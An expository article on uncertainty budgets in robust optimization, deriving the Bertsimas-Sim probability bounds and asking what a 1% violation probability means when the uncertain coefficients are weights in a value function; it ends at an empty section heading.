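# Sizing uncertainty budgets by probability when value functions have no frequencies

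## What is an uncertainty budget, and what does it have to do with probability?

Robust optimization is a branch of applied mathematics for making decisions that depend on uncertain numbers. The decision-maker specifies a range of values that these numbers might take and looks for the best decision that remains acceptable across the whole range. An uncertainty budget limits the range by capping how far the numbers may differ, in total, from their best estimates. A larger budget protects the decision against larger errors but rules out more options that would probably have turned out fine. Engineers and financial analysts often choose a budget that keeps the probability that the decision fails below a threshold such as 1%.

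The same method can protect a decision against uncertainty about values, such as how much a year of healthy life should count relative to a cleaner river. In that case, it is much less clear what the 1% refers to.

### Constraints with uncertain coefficients

An optimization problem consists of a quantity to make as large or as small as possible and some constraints that every solution must satisfy. A linear constraint has the form

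a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b.

In a factory, x₁ might be the number of units of the first product, a₁ the machine hours that one unit takes, and b the machine hours available. The planner chooses the x's but rarely knows the a's, which are the coefficients, exactly. Suppose a unit of the first product takes about 3 hours but could take anything from 2.5 to 3.5. Then the coefficient's nominal value, or best estimate, is 3, and its maximum deviation, written â₁, is 0.5.

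Errors of this size can matter a good deal, because the best plan on paper tends to use every available hour, leaving no slack if a coefficient turns out slightly worse than expected. *The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2001) cites a case study of standard test problems by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, who warned that even slight data errors can make the ordinary best solution "completely meaningless from a practical viewpoint".

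Robust optimization deals with this by using an uncertainty set, the collection of input values the planner wants to guard against. A decision is robust if it satisfies the constraint for every value in the set. This definition doesn't involve probability. *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2008) describes this model of uncertainty as deterministic and notes that it may be the only reasonable approach when the uncertainty is not random or when nobody has information about its distribution. This makes the method look suitable for values.

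The oldest version is in Soyster's *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming* (1973), which defines the acceptable decisions through whole sets of possible data instead of single inequalities. Where each coefficient has its own interval, this amounts to full protection, meaning the plan must work even if every coefficient takes its worst value at once. To ensure this, the planner holds back a reserve of â₁|x₁| + â₂|x₂| + … + âₙ|xₙ|, the most that all the deviations together could add to the left-hand side. As long as the intervals are right, the constraint cannot fail. But the factory must plan for a day on which every product runs as slowly as it can, and gives up a lot of output to do so.

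Bertsimas and Sim considered this too conservative because all the coefficients are unlikely to go wrong together. They introduced an uncertainty budget, written Γ. The planner measures each deviation as a share of its own maximum, so a coefficient that moves from 3 hours to 3.25, when it could have moved to 3.5, uses half a unit of the budget. Γ caps the sum of these shares, and the planner protects the decision against every combination of deviations within the cap. In the worst such combination with Γ = 2, the two coefficients with the largest values of âⱼ|xⱼ| go to their harmful extremes and the others stay at their nominal values. With Γ = 2.5, a third coefficient also goes halfway to its extreme. The planner needs a reserve equal to the damage from this worst combination.

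At Γ = 0 the reserve is zero, and the problem is the same as if the nominal values were certain. At Γ = n, where n is the number of uncertain coefficients, the reserve is Soyster's. Values of Γ in between trade some protection for a better planned result. The "price of robustness" in the paper's title is how much of the planned result the planner gives up for protection.

### Choosing the budget by a probability

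None of this determines which Γ to use. A planner with 100 uncertain coefficients may not know whether to guard against 20 or 40 units of total deviation, but most people have a view on how often they could tolerate a failure. Optimization already had a tradition of stating requirements in that form.

A chance constraint requires that a decision's probability of violating a given constraint be at most a stated level ε, such as 1%. *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) developed this approach for planning over time under uncertainty. *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (Charnes and Cooper, 1963) describes it as an approach that "permits constraint violations up to specified probability limits". *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) presents it as a compromise, since satisfying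 the constraint for every possible value of the data could be too costly or even impossible.

Imposing the chance constraint directly, without a budget, can be difficult. Nemirovski and Shapiro point out that the planner would need to know the probability distribution of the data, which is not always easy in practice. Also, sometimes the only way to check a chance constraint is to simulate the uncertain data over and over, which takes a lot of computation when ε is small.

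A portfolio problem in the survey by Bertsimas and colleagues illustrates the difference. They took ten risky assets and 300 past monthly returns, and looked for portfolios that combine a high expected return with a low probability of losing money. Solving the probabilistic problem exactly for eight levels of return took about 5.2 hours. Solving 600 robust versions, with three types of uncertainty set at 200 sizes each, took a little under ten minutes. One of the three types was the budget set just described, and its portfolios were usually somewhat cautious when the past returns were exactly right. Their performance was also the least affected, and barely changed, when the researchers altered each return at random by up to 2%. With the altered returns, at least one robust approach now beat the exact solution at every level of return.

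The robust constraint in this example contains no probability, but each portfolio that satisfies it still has some probability of loss. As a rough rule, a larger uncertainty set means a lower expected return and a smaller chance of losing money, so a designer can choose an acceptable probability of loss and work backwards to the size of the set. Bertsimas and Sim proved a bound that allows this for the budget Γ without full knowledge of the distribution, provided that the coefficients vary independently and symmetrically around their nominal values. With 100 uncertain coefficients, a budget of 24.3, about a quarter of full protection, is enough to keep the probability of violating the constraint below 1%.

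### What the probability could mean

For the portfolio, "probability of loss" has a fairly plain meaning because the returns come from a record of 300 months, and one can count the months in which a given portfolio would have lost money. Other applications have no such record, so the meaning of the probability depends on how one interprets probability. Hennig (2020), in *Frequentism-as-model*, accepts that statisticians may use different interpretations for different problems, but holds that an analysis's probability results have no meaning if the interpretation is unclear within that analysis.

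On the frequency reading, the probability of an event is the share of cases in which it happens. If a constraint failed in 3 months out of 300, its probability of violation was 1%. Counting actual cases works badly when there are few of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* notes that a coin tossed exactly once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias. Many frequentists therefore appeal to an idealization, and Hennig describes the probability of an event as the limit of its relative frequency if a random experiment were repeated forever. A quantity's sampling distribution gives how often it takes each of its values over repeated draws. A frequency also depends on which cases one counts. The share of men who live to 80 differs from the share of non-smokers who do, and frequencies alone do not determine which share is the probability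 for a man who doesn't smoke.

A credence is a person's degree of belief, expressed as a probability. It can concern an event that happens only once, so someone can have a credence of 0.3 that a particular candidate will win a particular election. One traditional way to measure a credence is by betting, where a person whose credence is 0.3 considers 30 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the candidate wins. People whose credences break the rules of probability will consider some collection of bets fair even though it is certain to lose them money, and philosophers have used this result to argue that rational credences must obey those rules. But a person can obey them and still hold very strange opinions. Some authors also require credences to be well calibrated, meaning that they match the corresponding frequencies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts the philosopher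 Frank Ramsey's example of a person who sees a yellow toadstool and wonders whether it is unwholesome. Ramsey thought the best credence to have is, in general, the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome.

Sometimes the evidence seems too weak to support a single probability. Suppose an urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing a red marble is 1/3, but the probability of drawing a blue one could be anything from 0 to 2/3. One can represent this imprecise state of belief with a credal set, which is the set of all probability distributions that fit the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion. The upper probability of an event is the highest probability that any distribution in the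 set assigns to it, which is 2/3 for drawing a blue marble. A cautious designer with a credal set could require the upper probability of violation, not just a middling estimate, to stay below 1%.

Coverage, a related term from statistics, is the frequency with which a procedure for building sets produces one that contains the true value. If a statistician computes an interval from each of many samples and 95% of the intervals contain the true value, the procedure's coverage is 95%. This does not by itself give the probability that a particular computed interval contains the true value.

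### A policy with 100 uncertain weights

Suppose a government judges policies with a value function, which is a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are. Its value function is a weighted sum of 100 considerations, among them life expectancy, household income, quiet streets and the survival of a rare orchid. A policy achieves some result sⱼ on each consideration j, and the weight wⱼ expresses how much one unit of that consideration counts. The policy's total score is

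w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀₀s₁₀₀,

and the government will adopt a policy only if this total is at least 200 points. To keep the example simple, assume that the government knows the results of each policy perfectly well. Only the weights are uncertain.

Each weight has a nominal value and an interval around it. A value function is admissible if nothing the government knows or has settled about values rules it out, which here means that all its weights lie in their intervals. We also assume that moving any one of the 100 weights to the harmful end of its interval lowers the policy's score by one point, so the weights contribute equally to the possible loss. The harmful end is the lower one for a consideration on which the policy does well and the upper one for a consideration on which it does badly.

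Let ηⱼ (eta) be the scaled adverse deviation of weight j. It is 1 when the weight is at the harmful end of its interval, 0 at the nominal value and −1 at the helpful end. The true total is the nominal total minus the sum of the 100 η's. A policy needs a nominal total of 200 with no protection, 200 + Γ with a budget of Γ, and 300 with full protection.

Take a policy that meets this requirement with nothing to spare. It fails exactly when

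η₁ + η₂ + … + η₁₀₀ > Γ.

Bertsimas and Sim derived a similar condition for coefficients of unequal importance, in which less damaging deviations count for less. Their condition is necessary for failure but not sufficient. The condition here is both, because the contributions are equal and there is no slack.

With Γ = 24.3, the policy has a nominal total of 224.3. If 25 weights are at their harmful ends and the rest are at their nominal values, the total falls to 199.3 and the policy fails. It also fails if 60 weights are each off by half their maximum in the harmful direction, since that lowers the total by 30 points. But if 60 weights are at their harmful ends and the other 40 are at their helpful ends, the net loss is only 20 points and the policy passes, even though every weight deviates as far as it can and the total deviation far exceeds the budget.

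Such a modest budget can come with such a low probability of violation because errors of this kind offset each other. If the weights were independent random draws, symmetric around their nominal values, the harmful and helpful errors would largely cancel, and the sum would exceed 24.3 in fewer than 1% of draws. But nobody draws the weights. How much quiet streets matter compared with household income does not seem to be the outcome of any repeatable experiment, and the government has one value function to get right, so it is unclear what "1% violation" means.

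## How is the size of the budget derived, and what does each assumption contribute?

Suppose for now that the 100 weights in the policy example were random draws. The 1% then has a definite meaning, and we can see which step of the derivation fails when an assumption is false.

The policy stays fixed and, as before, fails when the sum of the scaled adverse deviations, S = η₁ + … + ηₙ, exceeds Γ. Each deviation lies between −1 and 1. Bertsimas and Sim assume that the deviations are independent, so knowing some of them doesn't help predict the rest, and symmetric, so a deviation of 0.4 is as likely as one of −0.4. Otherwise the distributions can be anything.

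### The exponential bound

The derivation starts from Markov's inequality. If a quantity is never negative, the probability that it reaches some level is at most its expected value divided by that level. For example, if the average income in a town is $30,000 and nobody has a negative income, at most a tenth of the residents can earn $300,000 or more.

S can be negative, so the inequality does not apply to it directly. But exp(θS), the number e raised to the power θS, is always positive. Here θ (theta) is any positive number, to be chosen later. Since S reaches Γ exactly when exp(θS) reaches exp(θΓ),

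P(S ≥ Γ) ≤ E[exp(θS)] / exp(θΓ),

where P stands for probability and E for expected value. This step needs neither independence nor symmetry.

Independence comes in next. Because S is a sum, exp(θS) is a product with one factor for each weight. In general the expected value of a product differs from the product of the expected values, but for independent quantities the two are equal:

E[exp(θS)] = E[exp(θη₁)] × E[exp(θη₂)] × … × E[exp(θηₙ)].

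It is now enough to find a limit for a single factor. Written as a series,

exp(θη) = 1 + θη + θ²η²/2! + θ³η³/3! + θ⁴η⁴/4! + …

The odd terms average to zero because η is distributed symmetrically around zero. The even powers of η are at most 1, so the expected value of each factor is at most 1 + θ²/2! + θ⁴/4! + …. Each term of this series is no larger than the corresponding term of exp(θ²/2) = 1 + θ²/2 + θ⁴/8 + …, so the expected value of each factor is at most exp(θ²/2).

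Multiplying the n factors together gives

P(S ≥ Γ) ≤ exp(nθ²/2 − θΓ).

This holds for every positive θ, so the planner can pick the θ that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is θ = Γ/n. The exponent becomes Γ²/2n − Γ²/n, and the result is

P(S ≥ Γ) ≤ exp(−Γ²/2n).

If the weights are not equally important, each ηⱼ carries a multiplier between 0 and 1. The multipliers can only shrink the factors, so the same bound holds. The bound therefore doesn't depend on which policy the government chooses, and the government can fix Γ before comparing policies. Setting the bound equal to 1% and solving for Γ gives about 3.03√n, or 30.3 for 100 weights.

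### The binomial bound

The budget of 24.3 quoted earlier comes from a sharper bound. At Γ = 24.3 the exponential bound is still about 5%.

The sharper bound compares the deviations with coin tosses. Suppose a fair coin decides each weight, with heads putting it at the harmful end of its interval and tails at the helpful end. If h of the n coins land heads, the total deviation is h − (n − h) = 2h − n. This reaches Γ when h is at least ν = (n + Γ)/2. When ν is a whole number, the probability of that many heads is

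B(n, Γ) = [C(n, ν) + C(n, ν + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(n, l) is the number of ways to choose l coins out of n. When ν falls between two whole numbers, B(n, Γ) lies proportionately between the two neighbouring probabilities. Bertsimas and Sim proved that for any Γ of at least 1, independent and symmetric deviations reach a total of Γ with probability at most B(n, Γ).

The proof adds one deviation at a time. Independence means that the value of the last deviation doesn't affect the distribution of the others. Symmetry lets the proof pair each possible value of the last deviation with its opposite and average the two resulting probabilities. The bound on this average is largest when the last deviation is at one of its extremes, as it always is in a coin toss.

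The bound B is tight (some distribution attains it) when the weights are equally important, Γ is a whole number and n + Γ is even. For n = 100 and Γ = 24, B is the probability of getting at least 62 heads from 100 coins, which is 1.05%. It can't be improved without further assumptions about the distributions. Raising the budget to 24.3 brings B just below 1%.

Further assumptions can make the budget much smaller. *Probabilistic Guarantees in Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, den Hertog and Pauphilet, 2021) lists several that other researchers have used. If the deviations are also unimodal, so that values near zero are more likely than values near the extremes, the exponential bound improves to exp(−3Γ²/2n). For 100 weights, this reduces the 1% budget from 30.3 to 17.5. Unimodality rules out a coin toss between the two extremes, which many people would find an odd description of their uncertainty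 about a weight.

### Why the budget grows with the square root of n

Bertsimas and Sim calculated the budgets that keep the probability of violation below 1% for several numbers of uncertain coefficients:

| Uncertain coefficients (n) | Γ from the exponential bound | Γ from the binomial bound | Binomial budget as a share of n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 82% |
| 100 | 30.3 | 24.3 | 24% |
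| 200 | 42.9 | 33.9 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 135.7 | 105 | 5% |

With five coefficients, the budget must be 5, which is full protection. Five fair coins all land heads with probability 1/32, or about 3%, so any smaller budget could fail more often than the planner allows. With 2,000 coefficients, a twentieth of full protection is enough.

The difference comes from cancellation. The standard deviation of a random quantity measures how far it typically falls from its mean. When independent quantities are added, the squares of their standard deviations add up too. Each coin toss contributes 1 to that sum, so the total of n tosses has a standard deviation of √n. With 100 tosses, the total is typically about 10 away from its mean, although it could reach 100. For large n the total is close to normally distributed, and a normal quantity exceeds its mean by more than 2.33 standard deviations only 1% of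 the time, so the binomial budget is close to 2.33√n + 1. Quadrupling the number of coefficients roughly doubles the budget and halves its share of n.

Some researchers skip the target probability and use this scaling directly. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) deals with sequences of decisions whose consequences have uncertain probabilities. It sets the budget for a vector of S components at √S times the maximum deviation of one component, citing the central limit theorem. For a large number of independent and symmetric deviations, a budget of √n would allow a violation probability of up to about 16%. This figure is only a rough guide to that model, because its components must add up to 1. When one rises, others have to fall, so they can't be fully independent. People often require the weights in a value function to add up to 1 as well.

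### What protection costs

Bertsimas and Sim tested the method on a knapsack problem, in which a planner chooses the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. There were 200 items with nominal weights between 20 and 29, a limit of 4,000, and an error of up to 10% in each weight. With no protection, the best load was worth 5,592. Full protection reduced this by 5.5%, to 5,283. A budget of 36.8 lowered the bound on the probability of overloading to 0.57% and reduced the value by only 1.54%. Raising the budget to 59.4 lowered the bound to below 0.002% and reduced the value by 2.43% in total.

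The results were much less favourable for PILOT4, a standard test problem with 411 constraints and 1,000 variables. Bertsimas and Sim treated coefficients such as 717.562256 as uncertain by up to 2% because they looked unnecessarily precise. No constraint had more than 29 of these coefficients, and 21 constraints had just one. Full protection worsened the result by 7.11%. Accepting a 2.3% probability of violation reduced this loss to 6.90%, and accepting 15.9% reduced it only to 6.51%. Bertsimas and Sim attribute this to the small number of uncertain coefficients in each constraint. When only a few errors can occur, the planner can't count on them to cancel and has to prepare for something close to the worst case.

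They also checked the bound by simulation. For a portfolio of 150 stocks, they drew 10,000 sets of returns in which each stock ended up at the top or the bottom of its range with equal probability. The share of cases in which the portfolio fell short of its protected return was close to the theoretical bound. This is expected, because the bound is designed for returns that behave like coin tosses, as the simulated ones did. The simulation checks the mathematics but doesn't show that real returns behave this way.

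Each of these probabilities applies to a single constraint. If a policy has to satisfy ten constraints and each has a violation probability of at most 1%, the probability of violating at least one could be as high as 10%. The 2021 paper by Bertsimas and colleagues adds up the separate bounds in this way for a problem with ten production sites and 50 customers. For small budgets the sum was more than 1, so it gave no information about the probability of a violation.

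### Protection with an ellipsoid

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski had earlier proposed a different way to calculate the reserve. In its simplest form, the planner takes the most damage that each coefficient could do, squares these amounts, adds them up, takes the square root and multiplies by a safety factor Ω (omega):

reserve = Ω √(â₁²x₁² + â₂²x₂² + … + âₙ²xₙ²).

The coefficient values that this reserve covers form an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, around the nominal values. Under the same assumptions of independence and symmetry, the probability of violation is at most exp(−Ω²/2). Because this formula doesn't contain n, Ω = 3.03 is enough for 1% however many coefficients are uncertain. The number of coefficients still affects the reserve through the sum under the square root. In the policy example, each of the 100 weights can lower the total by one point, so the reserve is 3.03 × √100 = 30.3 points,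 the same as the budget that the exponential bound requires.

The two methods give different reserves when some weights matter more than others. Suppose 30 of the weights can each lower a policy's value by one point and the other 70 don't affect it. A budget of 30.3 covers all 30 deviations in full, so the government holds back 30 points. The ellipsoid requires only 3.03 × √30, or about 16.6 points. But if only one weight mattered, the government would hold back 3.03 points under the simple ellipsoid, even though the policy could lose at most one. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's full version avoids this by combining the ellipsoid with the intervals.

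Bertsimas and Sim compared the reserves of the budget and the ellipsoid in general, setting Γ to Ω√n so that both methods had the same bound. At worst, the budget's reserve is larger than the ellipsoid's by a factor that grows as the fourth root of n. The ellipsoid's reserve can also be the larger of the two, but only by a factor that does not grow with n. When they treated the importance of each coefficient as random, the two reserves were on average of the same order of magnitude. They considered the comparison inconclusive and argued for the budget more on computational grounds, since the robust problem remains linear and extends easily to whole-number decisions, such as which items to load.

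Some of the budget's excess caution comes from the bound and disappears once the decision is known. In the 2021 paper, Bertsimas and colleagues give a second bound for a known decision, exp(−r²/2D), where r is the decision's actual reserve and D is the sum of the squared damages. For the policy with 30 relevant weights and a reserve of 30 points, this bound is exp(−900/60), or about three in ten million, so the government could have held back far less and still met its 1% target.

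### Deviations that are not symmetric

The exponential bound doesn't really need symmetry. Wassily Hoeffding proved a more general inequality in 1963, and the part of his argument that replaces symmetry is short. The graph of exp(θη) curves upwards, so between η = −1 and η = 1 it lies below the straight line that joins its endpoints:

exp(θη) ≤ ½(1 − η) exp(−θ) + ½(1 + η) exp(θ).

The expected value of the right-hand side depends only on the mean of η. If the mean is zero, the expected value is ½[exp(θ) + exp(−θ)], the earlier series without its odd terms. If the mean is negative, the expected value is smaller. The rest of the derivation is then unchanged.

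MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the general form. If independent quantities each lie between aⱼ and bⱼ, the probability that their sum exceeds its expected value by t or more is at most exp(−2t² / Σ(bⱼ − aⱼ)²). Here each interval has length 2, so the denominator is 4n, and with t = Γ the bound is again exp(−Γ²/2n). The bound applies even to quite lopsided errors. For example, a weight could have an 80% chance of being a quarter of the way to its harmful end and a 20% chance of being all the way at its helpful end, since the mean deviation is 0.25 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.

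The proof of the binomial bound does not extend to lopsided deviations in the same way, because it pairs each deviation with its exact opposite. Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding's inequalities*, proved a weaker bound for deviations with mean zero. The probability that they total at least Γ is at most e (about 2.72) times the corresponding coin-toss probability, with a slightly different interpolation between whole numbers of heads. For 100 weights, this gives a 1% budget of about 27.7, compared with 24.3 for symmetric deviations and 30.3 from the exponential bound. Bentkus called finding the best constant for independent quantities a very difficult problem. The binomial bound may still hold for lopsided deviations, but a planner cannot infer this from Bertsimas and Sim's theorem.

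The requirement on the mean is much harder to give up. If each deviation has a mean of 0.1, the weights are on average a tenth of the way towards their harmful ends. For 100 weights, the expected total is then 10, and a budget of 30.3 leaves a margin of only 20.3. Hoeffding's inequality then bounds the probability of exceeding the budget at about 13%. To get back to 1%, the government would need a budget of 40.3. With 2,000 weights, the same bias would add 200 to a budget of 135.7. The total random error grows with √n because individual errors partly cancel, but the total bias grows with n, so it dominates when n is large.

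Such a bias is easy to imagine in vehicle routing. *When Is Two-Stage Sample Robust Optimization Asymptotically Optimal?* (2026) lists uncertain travel times in routing among the applications of the budget set, and also studies a one-sided version of the set in which deviations can't be negative. If a van can be late but never early relative to its nominal time, the deviations have a positive mean and no early arrivals offset the late ones. The planner could restore the bound by using the average travel time as the nominal value, but this requires knowing the average. Similarly, a government might consistently overrate the considerations on which its own policies do well. Even if each weight were only slightly off, the total error would still be large.

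### Deviations that are not independent

The bounds fail without independence. Suppose a single coin flip decides all 100 deviations, with heads putting every weight at its harmful end and tails putting every weight at its helpful end. Each deviation is still symmetric and lies between −1 and 1, but the total is now either 100 or −100, so the policy fails with probability 1/2 for every budget below 100.

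Without independence, the derivation fails at the step that factors E[exp(θS)] into a product. The derivation selects θ = 0.303 for a budget of 30.3, and at that value independence would keep E[exp(θS)] below 100. If a single coin determines every term, E[exp(θS)] is the average of exp(30.3) and exp(−30.3), which is more than 7 trillion.

A probability of 1/2 is not even the worst possibility. Suppose we know only that each deviation lies between −1 and 1 and has mean zero. The total S then has mean zero and can't fall below −n, so S + n is never negative and has mean n. Markov's inequality gives

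P(S ≥ Γ) = P(S + n ≥ n + Γ) ≤ n/(n + Γ).

The deviations attain this limit if they all equal Γ/n with probability n/(n + Γ) and all equal −1 otherwise. Each deviation then has mean zero, and the total is exactly Γ in the first case. So n/(n + Γ) is the highest possible probability of a total of at least Γ. (In credal set terms, it is the upper probability for someone who knows only the intervals and the means.) For 100 weights and a budget of 24.3, it is about 80%. As Γ approaches 100, this probability falls only to 50%. At Γ = 100 the total can equal the budget but never exceed it, so the policy is safe.

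Adding symmetry back doesn't help. Suppose that with probability 100/124, exactly 62 weights chosen at random are at their harmful ends and the other 38 are at their helpful ends, and that otherwise all 100 are at their helpful ends. Each weight is then equally likely to be at either end, since its probability of being at the harmful end is 0.62 × 100/124 = 1/2. But the total is 24 in about 81% of cases, and a policy with a budget just below 24 would fail in all of them. The deviations are also exchangeable, since their joint probability doesn't depend on their order, so exchangeability can't replace independence here.

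Bertsimas and colleagues looked for weaker guarantees that still hold under dependence. One is the exponential bound exp(−Γ²/2n²), which has n² where the original had n. For a 1% violation probability, it requires Γ to be at least 3.03n. Since Γ = n already gives full protection, the bound is of no use for sizing budgets.

Another of their bounds limits the probability of violation to the variance of the total (its standard deviation squared) divided by Γ². If no two deviations are correlated, the variance is at most n. For 100 weights and a target of 1%, this requires Γ = 100, which is again full protection. Zero correlation is a weaker assumption than independence, and the difference has a large effect on the budget. If each pair of deviations has a correlation of 0.1, the variance can be as high as 100 + 100 × 99 × 0.1 = 1,090. The standard deviation is then 33 instead of 10, and the bound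 is still 11% at Γ = 100. With a fixed positive correlation, the standard deviation grows in proportion to n once n is large, so adding more weights no longer reduces the budget needed as a fraction of n.

The inequality above also holds under some forms of dependence. Bentkus proved it for martingale differences, meaning that each deviation has an expected value of zero whatever the earlier ones turned out to be. Large early errors can make large later errors more likely, for instance, as long as the later errors' expected value stays zero. The exponential bound holds too, because each new factor is still at most exp(θ²/2) on average, given the earlier deviations. With a single coin for all the weights, the condition fails because the first deviation reveals all the others.

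So the bound mainly requires that an error in one weight not be evidence about the direction of the error in the next. This is demanding for a value function, because someone who gives too little weight to the interests of future people will probably underrate the orchid, the cleaner river and several other considerations together.

### Counting sources of error

Bertsimas and Sim offer a way to deal with errors that have common causes. In their correlated model, a limited number of independent sources of error affect all the coefficients:

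true coefficient j = nominal value + g₁ⱼη₁ + g₂ⱼη₂ + … + g_Kⱼη_K.

Each ηₖ now belongs to one of K sources rather than to a coefficient. It is again symmetric and lies between −1 and 1. The amount by which source k can move coefficient j is gₖⱼ. The budget caps the total deviation of the sources. To find the reserve, the planner adds up each source's effects across the constraint and protects against the most damaging combination within the cap. The probability of violation is then at most B(K, Γ), the binomial bound with the number of sources in place of the number of coefficients.

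Dependence between the weights can greatly increase the budget. Suppose the 100 weights depend on ten independent questions, such as how much future people count, and each question moves ten of the weights to their harmful ends together. Each question can then take ten points from the policy. According to the table above, ten independent errors need a budget of 8.2 for a 1% violation probability, so the government must hold back 82 points, compared with 24.3 if all the weights were independent. With five questions that each move 20 weights, it would need full protection.

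The effects of a source can also cancel within a policy. If a source raises the weight of five considerations on which the policy does well and five on which it does equally badly, the total score hardly changes, and the policy needs almost no reserve against that source. To take advantage of this, the planner has to know how each source changes each coefficient, which requires much more information than the intervals alone.

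*A Utility Theory Based Interactive Approach to Robustness in Linear Optimization* (2013) bases its bounds on the same kind of model. According to the paper, each random variable represents a major source of uncertainty, and in practice there are few of them compared with the size of the problem. If that is typical, many applications are closer to the top of the table than the bottom, and their budgets save less than the number of coefficients suggests.

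Counting coefficients can also give absurd results. Suppose the government divides each of its 100 considerations into four, so that "quiet streets" becomes quiet mornings, afternoons, evenings and nights, each with a quarter of the original effect on the score. There are now 400 weights, and the exponential bound gives a budget of 60.7. But each unit is worth only a quarter of a point, so the reserve falls from 30.3 points to 15.2, even though the government has learned nothing about its values. The smaller reserve would be justified only if the errors in the four new weights were independent, but someone who is wrong about the importance of quiet mornings is probably wrong about quiet evenings in the same direction.

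## Why might value functions have no sampling distribution?

A budget of 24.3 keeps the probability of violation below 1% if the 100 weights are independent and symmetric random draws. For the weights to have a sampling distribution, something has to produce them repeatedly, as a factory produces new machine hours every day. Whether anything does this for values depends on why the government is uncertain about them. It may think that one value function is correct but not know which, doubt that any single one is correct, or face many because its citizens disagree. What counts as a violation differs between these situations.

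### One correct value function that nobody knows

Suppose there is a fact about how much quiet streets matter compared with household income, perhaps because moral questions have true answers or because the government has definite values that it can't put into numbers. For a given policy, the scaled adverse deviations then add up to a fixed total, which either exceeds the budget or doesn't. We may never find out which, but the policy's frequency of violation is 0 or 1, like the frequency of heads for a coin tossed only once.

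Preference robust optimization, which protects decisions against uncertainty about the decision-maker's own preferences, often starts without a sampling distribution for those preferences. Wu, Haskell and colleagues (2022), in *Preference robust optimization with quasi-concave choice functions for multi-attribute prospects*, attribute the uncertainty to people's inability to state their preferences precisely, inaccurate models of behaviour and scarce records of past choices. In one of their examples, a customer judges mobile phones by nine features, such as price, battery and customer service. The customer's true choice function scores one phone 1.980 and another 1.970. An analyst who knows the weights of the nine features but assumes a standard utility formula scores them 1.723 and 1.724, and so recommends the wrong phone.

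The recommendation is wrong because the example stipulates a true choice function. If the government's values are like the customer's, a violation similarly means that the government mistakenly accepts a policy that the correct value function would reject.

### Incomplete preferences

Standard utility theory assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options a person either prefers one of them or is indifferent. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, considered this perhaps the most questionable axiom of the theory and worked out what remains without it. It is still possible to give every option a number such that preferred options get higher numbers. But a higher number no longer implies a preference, because one of any two different numbers is always higher, while the person may have no view about the two options. (Some of the paper's further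 results turned out to need stronger conditions, as Aumann (1964) explained in a correction.)

A single number per option therefore hides the gaps in a person's preferences. A set of utility functions can show them. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that such a set exists if the preferences satisfy the other standard axioms. The options in their theorem are lotteries, which lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. For a finite list of outcomes x, the person considers lottery p at least as good as lottery q exactly when

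Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x) for every u in the set U.

This is a multi-utility representation. The person prefers one option to another only if the first has at least as high a value under every function in U and a higher value under at least one. If p has a higher value under some functions and q has a higher value under others, the two options are unranked.

For example, suppose a city council can pay for a clinic, which would add 30 years of healthy life, or for a clean-up that would restore 6 kilometres of river. The council has decided that a kilometre of clean river is worth between 3 and 8 healthy years, and it has no view beyond that. Its set U contains one utility function for each exchange rate from 3 to 8. The clinic is worth 30 healthy years under all of them. The clean-up is worth 18 at the lowest rate and 48 at the highest, so the council's preferences don't rank the two projects.

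The council is not indifferent between the clinic and the river, because if it were, a slightly better clinic would beat the river. A clinic that adds 33 healthy years is better than the original clinic under every function, but it is still unranked against the river. The council can rank many other options. For example, a gamble with an even chance of 100 healthy years or nothing is worth 50 under every function, so it beats both the clinic and the river.

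Now suppose the council requires every project to be worth at least 25 healthy years. The clinic always meets this requirement, but the river project meets it only if a kilometre is worth at least about 4.17 healthy years. A correct exchange rate would settle whether the river project violates the requirement. With incomplete preferences there is no correct rate, so the council has to decide what counts as a violation. The river project violates the requirement if failing under one value function is enough, but not if a project has to fail under all of them.

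The council might prefer to ask what share of the functions the project fails under. Rates below 4.17 make up 23% of the range from 3 to 8. But the council could equally well express the exchange rate as kilometres of river per healthy year, and the same failing functions would then make up 45% of the range from 1/8 to 1/3. Guarro (2014), in *Open Conceptual Questions in the Application of Uncertainty Analysis*, discusses a related problem in engineering risk assessment. An analyst knows only that one quantity lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and another between 0.3 and 0.5. If the analyst treats the two as independent and equally likely to be anywhere in their ranges, their product is much more likely to be near the middle of its range than near the ends, so the analyst can't also claim to know nothing about where in its range the product lies.

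Calculating a percentage of value functions therefore requires a way to measure the set, and the council's preferences don't provide one. For the policy with 100 weights, the preferences determine which admissible value functions the policy fails under, but not whether those functions make up 1% of the set.

### People who disagree

When citizens have different value functions, the weights do have a sampling distribution, because the government could repeatedly select citizens at random. The policy has a separate total score for each person, and a violation occurs for everyone whose total is below 200. In a country of a million people, a 1% violation rate means that the policy is unacceptable under 10,000 people's values.

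The bound behind the budget still might not apply, because one person's 100 weights are unlikely to be independent. People who care unusually strongly about the orchid probably care more than average about the river too. A government that knew enough about its citizens to rule out such patterns could skip the bound and count the people for whom the policy fails.

The resulting frequency describes what people value, which is a separate matter from what is correct. If 30% of citizens give the orchid no weight, it doesn't follow that there is a 30% probability that the orchid doesn't matter. Someone who thinks there is a correct value function would need a further argument to infer that probability from the share of citizens.

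A group can also make decisions without using the frequency of each view among its members. Wu and colleagues describe a company that plans to invest in Europe and judges investments by market environment, profitability and market share. They suggest that the company could survey all its senior managers and calculate the most conservative estimate of the group's preferences. This worst-case estimate depends on which views the managers hold but not on how many hold each one.

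### One value function for every decision

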